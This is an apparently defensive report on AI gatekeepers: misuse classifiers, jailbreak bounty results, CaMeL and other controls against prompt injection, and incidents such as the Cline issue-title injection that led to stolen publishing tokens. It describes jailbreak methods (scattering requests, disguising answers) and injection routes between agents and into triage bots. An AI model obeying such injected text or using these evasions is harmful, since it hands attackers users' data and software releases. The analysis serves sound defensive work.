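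Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer. But two attacks that disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who got past the filters this way would probably have received worse help.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared the original design with three successors. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk breach was a method that worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

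| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaches | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large. In the last system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which takes more computation to run. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, so the system can block an exchange that both rate as moderately suspicious. However, an attack that the probe rates as harmless never reaches the classifier.

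The evidence for better security is weaker because there were few breaches. If the original design and the exchange classifier were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would arise by chance about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large between them and the original design would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. But the systems protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through.

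The new design also accounts for less of the fall in refusals than it first appears to. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the rate for their own version of the original design was only 0.073%.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

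In June 2026 Anthropic released **Claude Fable 5** with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. An older, weaker model answers the requests they flag, so a false alarm is less bad for the user than a refusal would be, and a lower threshold makes sense. By the earlier threshold formula, if a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for the user as no answer, the best threshold is almost ten times lower. The weaker model must still respond safely to the requests it receives, and it did not always do so in the Gray Swan coding tests.

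Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the weapons filters refused, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, the classifiers would intervene in about 5% of sessions with 50 requests.

Before the release, an external bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that within days of the release, researchers at Amazon had used a narrower method to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide a program that exploited one. In response, the US government ordered Anthropic to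 cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for every customer to comply. The company maintained that the method gave access only to routine defensive work.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block that one known method, so the figure is weak evidence of the worst-case miss rate. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

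Anthropic has since tried to reduce such false alarms. Its August retraining removed most biology-related blocks, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in unrelated tasks.

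In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage does not quantify that standard. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose of that delay was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

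The reasoning behind the release pause is consistent with the formula for a tolerable miss rate. A more capable model can do more harm per successful attack, so a filter that was adequate for the previous model may be inadequate for the next, even if it misses no more attacks.

### When another model is worth its cost

A second check that may block on its own pays for itself if

harmful items × m₁ × share of those misses it catches × cost of a miss > running cost + cost of the extra false alarms

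Suppose the hypothetical company receives 50,000 submissions a year, and its present gatekeeper misses 10% of the hostile ones. A second check costs $1.50 per submission and wrongly blocks another 2% of harmless submissions, at $20 each. That comes to about $95,000 a year. A miss costs the company $200,000 on average, after allowing for its later controls. The second check would then prevent these losses:

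| Hostile submissions a year | It catches 90% of the first check's misses | It catches 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3.6 million | $800,000 |
| 2 | $36,000 | $8,000 |

With 200 hostile submissions a year, either second check is worth its cost, even the one that mostly repeats the first check's mistakes. But adding that one still leaves an expected loss of $3.2 million a year, 32 times the $100,000 the company can bear. Adding the independent check instead leaves $400,000, four times that limit. With only two hostile submissions a year, the first check alone leaves an expected loss of $40,000, which is within the limit, and neither second check is worth its cost.

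These figures use average miss rates. Before paying for a second check to protect against adaptive attackers, the company should have a red team that knows about both checks try to get something past them, and see how much longer this takes than with one check. If the team gets past both almost as easily as one, the second check adds little protection against such attackers, even if it does well on ordinary items.

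The company should also compare the second model with other uses of the same money. In the code-review tests by Gong and colleagues, adding a conventional code scanner did about as well as switching to a stronger model, at roughly half the cost. If most of the remaining misses come from information that neither model receives, supplying it will probably help more than adding another model. If even the best pair of models leaves the expected loss far above the budget, the company needs a control that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

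## Putting deterministic controls around the gatekeeper

Ordinary software can enforce fixed rules around a gatekeeper, such as a list of permitted commands or the limits of a sandbox. Persuasive text cannot change any decision that these deterministic controls handle.

### What to leave to the model

An operator can sort the possible actions in this order:

1. Forbid by rule whatever the job never needs. A coding agent has no reason to read the passwords saved in a browser.
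2. Allow by rule whatever cannot do harm, such as listing the files in a project.
3. Contain as much of the rest as possible. Tests can run in a sandbox with no network connection, where a bad command damages only a temporary copy.
4. Give the model the decisions that remain and depend on context, such as whether the user's request covers publishing the code.

Bans come first because they should override any permission that turns out to be too broad. Whether an action is harmless also depends on what else the agent can do. Reading a customer file may do a great deal of damage if the agent can also send data out, but otherwise does little.

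Claude Code's auto mode, with its three tiers, follows a similar order, and so does Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor's classifier, called Auto-review like OpenAI's reviewer, mainly judges actions that allowlists and sandboxes have not already settled. According to Gomes and McPeak, it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It gives the agent an explanation, the agent can often find a safer approach, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked.

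These figures measure convenience and don't show how many of the blocks were correct or how many harmful actions got through. Cursor's classifier can also open files in the project, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does. This gives it information that auto mode's classifier lacks, but it lets an attacker who wrote one of those files address the classifier directly.

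When rules decide the easy cases, the model will probably make fewer errors in total but have higher error rates, because the remaining actions are the doubtful ones. An operator who adds a rule should therefore measure the model's error rates again on the actions it still reviews.

### Veto and grant

A gatekeeper that can only veto is much safer than one that can grant access. Let R be the set of actions that the rules permit, and M the set that the model approves. If the model can only veto, an action needs both approvals:

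permitted actions = R ∩ M

If the model can grant access, either approval is enough:

permitted actions = R ∪ M

However badly the model errs, R ∩ M contains nothing outside R. An attacker who controls every verdict only returns the operator to the protection of the rules. With R ∪ M, the same attacker can do anything the model has the power to approve. A useful compromise is to let the model grant only actions in a set C that the operator has fixed in advance:

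permitted actions = R ∪ (M ∩ C)

The attacker can then gain at most C, so the operator should choose C by asking what would happen if the model approved all of it.

A veto can still cause harm by stopping legitimate work, and an attacker may trigger one on purpose. The guarantee also disappears if managers loosen the rules because they trust the gatekeeper to catch whatever the rules no longer block.

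GitHub's Copilot approvals, introduced in September 2026, have this kind of limit. Administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A project could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the files that control logins, builds and releases. GitHub dismisses an approval if the author adds new commits, so nobody can get a harmless version approved and then merge a different one. Changes to permitted files can still do harm, since a malicious installation guide can tell readers to run a dangerous command.

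Google's agent for the Chrome browser clicks and types on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the model planning the agent's actions reads web pages, which exposes it to prompt injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, which keeps most of an attacker's text away from it. Some of that text could still reach the critic through the description, for example in a web address.

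Chrome's design keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. When the planning model proposes visiting a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant to the task. A wrong approval would give the agent access to an irrelevant site, so Chrome also applies fixed rules. Any address the model writes must be a known public one, because the agent could otherwise leak private data by putting it in the address. The user must confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The model also has no direct access to stored passwords.

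The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still presents the critic, the site limits and human approval of high-stakes steps as the basis of Chrome's protection. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate. University of Washington researchers got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to steal data from one site for another (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). They observed that the preconditions for this attack also existed in Chrome with Gemini, if a prompt injection succeeded.

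### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that Google says partly inspired Chrome's critic. The critic is a language model, whereas in CaMeL ordinary software makes the final check.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

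1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot make it send anything.
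4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as untrusted too, because it came from the email. The privileged model never sees it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

An attacker who wrote the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, but this left a gap because the attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's labels are meant to close that gap. They record where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and stay attached to anything computed from that value.

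*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models and found similar security but a much larger loss of usefulness. With CaMeL's policies off, the models completed 67% and 71% of the harmless tasks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, both models completed only 37.5% of the tasks, and none of 588 attacks succeeded. These attack counts exclude runs that did not finish.

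The policies therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented fewer than 1% of the attacks. Most of the protection in this test came from locking in the plan early. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not contain. This benchmark has few attacks that work by changing a value inside a legitimate plan, so these results do not show that the policies are useless.

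*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a different design, in which the agent receives only short summaries of sensitive data and ordinary software checks every action that affects the outside world. The protected agent completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 68 for an unprotected agent, and the design cut successful attacks from 198 of 629 to 4. The test used a different model and more kinds of task than CaMeL's, so the figures are not directly comparable.

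CaMeL also requires more computation and adds delay. On the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls and can take more than ten seconds to process ten emails. The same paper reports that reusing earlier plans and reading structured data with ordinary software can halve the delay.

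### Extending CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically carry over to the many systems that now divide a task among several agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, and the coordinator correctly treated it as untrusted. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

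The researchers fixed this by separating instructions from data whenever one agent calls another, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing text from a tool. In their tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when calls between agents also separated instructions from data. Two older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, the fixed set of attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, so the test provides little evidence of how much CaMeL would add for those models. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection does not depend on how well a model resists persuasion.

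On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. More capable models seem to handle planning in advance better, so these reductions may continue to shrink.

Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each click depends on what is visible. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with many branches, such as one for when a cookie notice appears. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add an action, but could steer the agent into the wrong branch. In one attack, the agent clicked an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which took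 it to the attacker's site.

The labels are also reliable only if the software tracks them correctly. A deterministic control behaves consistently, but it can make the same mistake every time. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. They wrote an alternative and used a proof checker to prove its tracking rules correct.

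### Separating approval from execution

A gatekeeper's approval is useful only if the approved action is the one that runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that divides the work among a planner that proposes actions, a gate that applies fixed rules, an executor that runs approved actions, and an auditor that examines the records. Neither the gate nor the executor relies on a language model's judgement.

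For comparison, Jing asked three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge 150 cases and to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Each model judged every case five times at temperature zero, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible. The five verdicts agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The models together permitted 78% of the dangerous operations, but this figure counts a request for confirmation as permission because an agent might approve its own request. If a person answered those requests, the figure could be much lower.

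The fixed gate always gives the same verdict on the same action, but its rules were still incomplete. Jing tried 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, with progressively more controls in place.

| Controls | Attacks permitted |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules that examine the text of a command | 43.6% |
| Full set of rules, approvals and records | 30.8% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% |

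The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the rules had let through. A sandbox only has to stop a dangerous command's effect, so unlike a text rule, it doesn't have to recognise the command in every possible wording.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 attacks that could test it took effect (7.6%). This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulation had predicted that five other attacks would take effect. In one of the real cases, the sandbox allowed a deletion outside the permitted folder because the file was on another drive. The simulation treated a block on writing to a location as a block on deleting there too.

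The whole system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), though the rules themselves had blocked none of them. Some of these blocks happened because the rules permitted work in a temporary folder and the sandbox did not.

Jing's tests also revealed weaknesses in the approvals. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file it would run, so an attacker could replace the file after approval. Making the executor check the file's exact contents increased the proportion of tampering attempts blocked from 61% to 90%. Approvals also had to expire after one use, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old one. SecureClaw's executor similarly refuses to send an email or payment if the recipient changes after approval.

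Testing found four defects that design reviews had missed. One caused the system to deny every request of certain kinds, which made it look stricter when it was broken. An operator should therefore test that the controls permit the requests they are supposed to permit, as well as block attacks.

### Fixed limits in a control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes similar limits around an assistant for electricity grid operators, which worked on a simulation of the Greek transmission network. Software outside the model allowed only listed tools, capped the number of steps, required an operator's approval for any action with side effects, and took every number in the results from the underlying calculations.

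These limits held in all 70 adversarial runs, which included injected instructions, false claims of authority and reused approvals, and in all 1,416 runs of a comparison between four models. Without the software, the same model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that should have required approval. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while the model took about two seconds.

The 70 runs were 14 tasks repeated five times, so they are weaker evidence than 70 different attacks. The restricted actions were only a simulated line failure and two forecasting jobs, and none of them switched real equipment. A test program played the operator and approved whatever the assistant proposed. In three runs, the assistant proposed simulating the failure of one line when the request named two. The software correctly waited for approval, but the operator would have had to notice the mistake.

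The limits also could not prevent mistakes within permitted actions. Every number the assistant displayed was genuine, but in 11 of 310 ordinary runs it chose the wrong tool or input, for example retrieving the solar forecast when the operator had asked for wind.

### A merge pipeline from submission to release

The same controls can limit the damage from a malicious pull request. In this hypothetical pipeline, a language model reviews every change and is allowed to approve some by itself.

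| Point | Fixed controls | What a malicious change can still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The author cannot write to the project directly | Nothing beyond the reviewers' time |
| Tests | The code runs in a temporary sandbox without passwords or network access | The sandbox, and more if it has a hole |
| Model review | The model can veto any change but approve only listed files, and has no tools that write or send | Nothing directly, but a wrong approval lets the change proceed |
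| Merge | The platform merges only the exact version reviewed | The computers of developers who download and run the latest code |
| Build | A separate machine without the release key makes the package | The build machine and the package |
| Release | A person authorises release to 1% of users for the first day | Those users' data, and everyone's if nobody notices in time |
| After release | Staff can withdraw the package | Data already stolen, and machines already compromised |

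The tests run before anyone has approved the code, so the sandbox has to be safe even if every submission is hostile. The review model should not hold the project's passwords, because an attacker who misled it could then get those as well as an approval. If the model could also merge changes and publish packages, one wrong approval would be enough to release a harmful change to every user.

The list of files limits which changes can be merged on the model's approval alone. A person has to approve any change to the program, the tests or the build instructions, so a mistaken approval from the model is not enough to merge it. The model can still veto these changes. For documentation, the worst result is probably that readers follow a dangerous instruction, so the project could also have software flag any new command or web address in a guide.

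The gradual release can raise the tolerable miss rate, but only if somebody notices the attack before it reaches every user. Earlier, the hypothetical company lost $2 million per successful attack and could tolerate a miss rate of 0.25%. Suppose the loss is proportional to the number of users affected. If staff caught every attack by the time it had reached 1% of users, the loss would fall to $20,000 and the tolerable miss rate would rise to 25%. If they caught only half the attacks at that point and missed the rest, the average loss would be $1.01 million and the tolerable miss rate would be about 0.5%. An attacker can also get past a one-day delay by writing code that does nothing for the first week. Before relying on the 25% figure, the company should test whether its monitoring would detect such an attack.

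### What the rules leave open

A list of forbidden actions blocks only what someone thought to include, as Jing's disguised commands show. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything not listed, but it also stops more legitimate work. It can still be too broad, like the advance approval that some Codex users gave to every "python" command.

The rules also need maintenance. A new tool may need a new policy, and CaMeL requires a description of the tool's output so that the privileged model can plan without seeing the output itself. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, and says he finds them difficult after two decades of work on application security. Rules that ask users for approval too often bring back approval fatigue. An operator can help by supplying sensible defaults and recording who added each exception, why, and when it expires.

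Some harm comes from actions that the user has deliberately permitted. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file, the agent pays the attacker, and the payment is the kind of action the user requested. Garby and colleagues' system resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, and both failures were of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues had already encountered the same case and said CaMeL was not meant to prevent it.

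A rule that stops the agent from following payment instructions in any file would block the attack, but it would also block the task. The bank could instead limit the amount, allow payments only to accounts the user has paid before, or hold payments to new accounts for a day. The attacker might still get some money, but the bank would know in advance how much a wrong decision could cost.

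## Judging whether the gatekeeper adds or subtracts security

After testing a gatekeeper and putting fixed limits around it, an operator still has to decide whether it makes the system safer. That depends on the check it replaces. A model that misses one harmful action in six is a large improvement on no check, but it could be worse than a person who reads every request.

### Comparing it with the old check

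The operator applies the expected-loss formula to both the old check and the gatekeeper, then compares the results. The gatekeeper's calculation also has to include any attacks that would be impossible without it and the chance that it makes the people who run the later controls less careful.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a human reviewer at the hypothetical company misses 20% of hostile submissions, and a gatekeeper would miss 10%. As before, later controls miss 10% of the attacks that reach them, and each successful attack costs $2 million. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10% chance each year of taking control of the gatekeeper and doing $2 million of damage.

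| Expected yearly loss | 200 hostile submissions a year | 2 hostile submissions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $8 million | $80,000 |
| Gatekeeper, if nothing else changes | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Gatekeeper that an attacker may take over | $4.2 million | $240,000 |
| The same, and later controls fail twice as often | $8.2 million | $280,000 |

A company under constant attack gains far more from the lower miss rate than it loses through the new way in. For a company that sees two attacks a year, the new way in does five times as much harm as the better detection prevents. In both columns, the gain from better detection disappears if later controls fail twice as often.

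Mistakes that both the gatekeeper and a human approver would make don't affect the comparison between them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Willison's complaint that auto mode, the approver in Claude Code, lets an agent install any package a project lists. In one incident, programmers and their tools downloaded compromised packages nearly 47,000 times in 46 minutes. A person reviewing the agent's requests would probably have allowed the installation too, since the project listed those packages. The weakness is serious, but returning to manual approval would not fix it.

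### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort issues, the messages in which users report bugs and request features. The bot was not a gatekeeper, because no security decision depended on its output. But many AI code reviewers have the same design, in which a model reads text from strangers while running inside the system that builds and releases the software. The bot saved the maintainers some reading but stopped no attacks, so any new way in that it gave attackers was a net loss of security.

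*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes the flaw. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the bot's instructions. The bot could run commands on the machine where it worked. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the bot's access to the project itself was limited to reading code and writing to issues. However, it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. By tampering with that storage, an attacker could take over the nightly job and steal its publishing tokens, the credentials used to publish a release. These tokens also worked for ordinary releases. When Khan put instructions in an issue title on a copy of the project, the bot followed them in every test.

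Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks, without a substantive reply. On 9 February Khan published the details. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. The page they checked afterwards showed no active tokens, because it did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked every token.

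At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, according to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as obsolete seven minutes later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received it.

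Accounts differ on how certain it is that the intruder came in through the bot. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan presumes the intruder used the bot, as the most obvious route, but considers this unconfirmed. Khan also found signs of tampering in nightly builds that Cline ran between 31 January and 3 February, before the disclosure.

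The seriousness of the harm is also disputed. Cline calls the added program, OpenClaw, benign, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that the release exposed users' data. But OpenClaw is an AI agent that nobody who updated Cline had agreed to install, and the person who shared Cline's post-mortem on a discussion site did not consider this benign. An operator estimating the loss from a similar flaw should consider everything the token allowed, including sending password-stealing software to the same machines.

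### The model's error and the permissions around it

If the intruder did come in through the bot, the model's error was to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. The damage also depended on three decisions people had made. They let the bot run commands, although sorting issues takes little more than reading and labeling them. They let it share storage with a job that held publishing tokens. And they used tokens for test releases that could also publish real releases. Changing any one of these decisions would have closed the route even if the model had obeyed every injected instruction, while a better model would only have made each attempt less likely to succeed.

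Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But anyone with the npm token could publish without going through Cline's release process, where that rule applied. Cline has since removed the shared storage from its publishing jobs and replaced the stored npm token with a system that verifies which job is publishing.

Datadog had a similar bot on one of its public projects, built with the same Anthropic component for running Claude on GitHub. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how, on 27 February 2026, an attacker that claimed to be an AI agent opened two issues containing injected instructions. The model recognised both as manipulation and went on sorting issues. Datadog's staff concluded that even if the model had obeyed, the attacker could not have reached sensitive credentials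 or put code into the project.

Hamsen and colleagues' conclusion about permissions matters more than the two refusals, because two failed attempts are weak evidence about the next one. They cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 tries has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. They counted more than 10,000 public workflows that use the same component, and an attacker can try them all.

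### How well people approve

People make mistakes too, so the operator needs to know how many attacks the existing check stops. Researchers have given human reviewers deliberately flawed code, and much of it passed. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises one experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected flaw. Many more found it when the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability.

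This suggests that the reviewers had the skill but weren't looking for security problems. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) tested this with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

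Before replacing its reviewers with a model, an organisation should therefore measure how well they find security flaws when asked to look for them. Asking is easy, but the effect may fade once reviewers have read the same reminder hundreds of times.

There is less direct evidence about people who approve an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. Much of the case for approval fatigue comes from older research on browser warnings and phone permissions, where people paid less attention to repeated prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with these findings but is weak evidence by itself.

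Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of this difference may reflect who keeps using the tool rather than a change in users' habits. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

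Resilient Cyber describes the change as a move from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work when a mistake is easy to undo, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the agent could empty a database before anyone notices a problem.

### When auto mode is an improvement

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. According to Resilient Cyber, the comparison with no prompts is the realistic one for a large share of users.

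The overall effect depends on how many careful approvers and how many people without prompts switch to auto mode. Suppose that careful approvers miss 5% of harmful actions (an invented figure) and that people without prompts miss all of them. Each careful approver who switches then adds 12 misses per hundred harmful actions, and each person who had no prompts removes 83. If everyone faces the same number of harmful actions, auto mode reduces total misses as long as careful approvers make up no more than about 87% of those who switch.

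Careful people may be careful because they work on systems where mistakes do more damage. If a miss on their systems does ten times as much damage as one elsewhere, auto mode increases the total damage once careful people make up about 41% of those who switch to it. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so more careful people probably use it now. An organisation can avoid this problem by setting the approval rule for each system and keeping manual approval on the few where a mistake would be hardest to repair.

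### Two deployments in code review

Datadog's detector of malicious pull requests is an example of a gatekeeper added to existing checks. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detector reads nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and sends its alerts to the security team. The first prototype had a false-alarm rate above 10%, which at that volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. After six months of work on the instructions and test data, the rate was 0.03%, or about three a week.

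For several months before launch, the team ran the detector in shadow mode, judging real pull requests without affecting them, and security staff checked every alert. The company's red team also tried to fool it. This process gives good evidence about false alarms but much less about misses. Together, the published accuracy and balanced accuracy suggest that only about 5% of the test changes were malicious. In a set of 500, that would be 25, too few to measure a miss rate precisely. The detector caught every malicious change in a collection of known package compromises, but an attacker would write something new.

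The attack of 27 February 2026 also tested the detector on a different Datadog project. That project had an ordinary programming flaw, which involved no language model, that let a pull request run commands in an automated job.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The attacker's command runs and fails |
| 5:26:58 | The detector alerts the security team |
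| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The second command runs |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless change on a separate branch |
| 16:28 | Staff merge a fix for the flaw |

The detector was right both times. Its first alert arrived 33 seconds after the pull request, but 16 seconds after the command had run. The damage stayed small because the attacked job held no critical credentials and could not change the project's main branch or its releases. Staff learned from the alert where to look, which helped, but an approver would have had to decide before the job started.

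A detector that can only raise alerts does little harm when it is wrong, as long as nobody removes another check because of it. Datadog later reported that its detector had also caught penetration tests (authorised attacks) and outside researchers looking for bugs.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, uses AI reviewers that can approve or block code changes. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers, including one for security, and a coordinating model that weighs their findings. In 30 days, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 changes. A typical review took under four minutes, while engineers had often waited hours for a first human review. Reviews cost $1.19 each on average, or about $156,000 for the month.

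The security reviewer rated 484 findings critical. Even if the entire bill is charged to those findings, each cost about $320, which is cheap if many were real. Cloudflare does not report how many were real, and the 484 may include duplicates, because the reviewers repeat a finding at each new review until somebody resolves it.

The company is proudest that engineers overrode the system on only 288 changes, or 0.6%. That is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since most changes were never blocked. The reviewers together produced about 7,400 critical findings, each enough to block a change, so engineers overrode at least 4% of blocked changes. Some false alarms may also never lead to an override, because complying with a mistaken objection is quicker than arguing.

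Misses are harder still to judge because Cloudflare gives no miss rate. The system leans towards approval, so a change with a single warning still passes. Cloudflare says the system does not replace human review and regularly misses some faults, such as a change that breaks another system or an error that depends on precise timing. The figures show that the system saves a great deal of waiting, but not whether it makes Cloudflare's code more secure, because that also depends on how carefully people now read changes it has approved.

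Cloudflare introduces some new requirements in stages. According to a later account of how it enforces engineering standards, the reviewer only makes a recommendation when a change breaches a newly approved standard. It can block changes for breaching that standard only after the company starts enforcing it. This gives staff time to find false alarms before they delay anyone's work.

### Attacks in the wild

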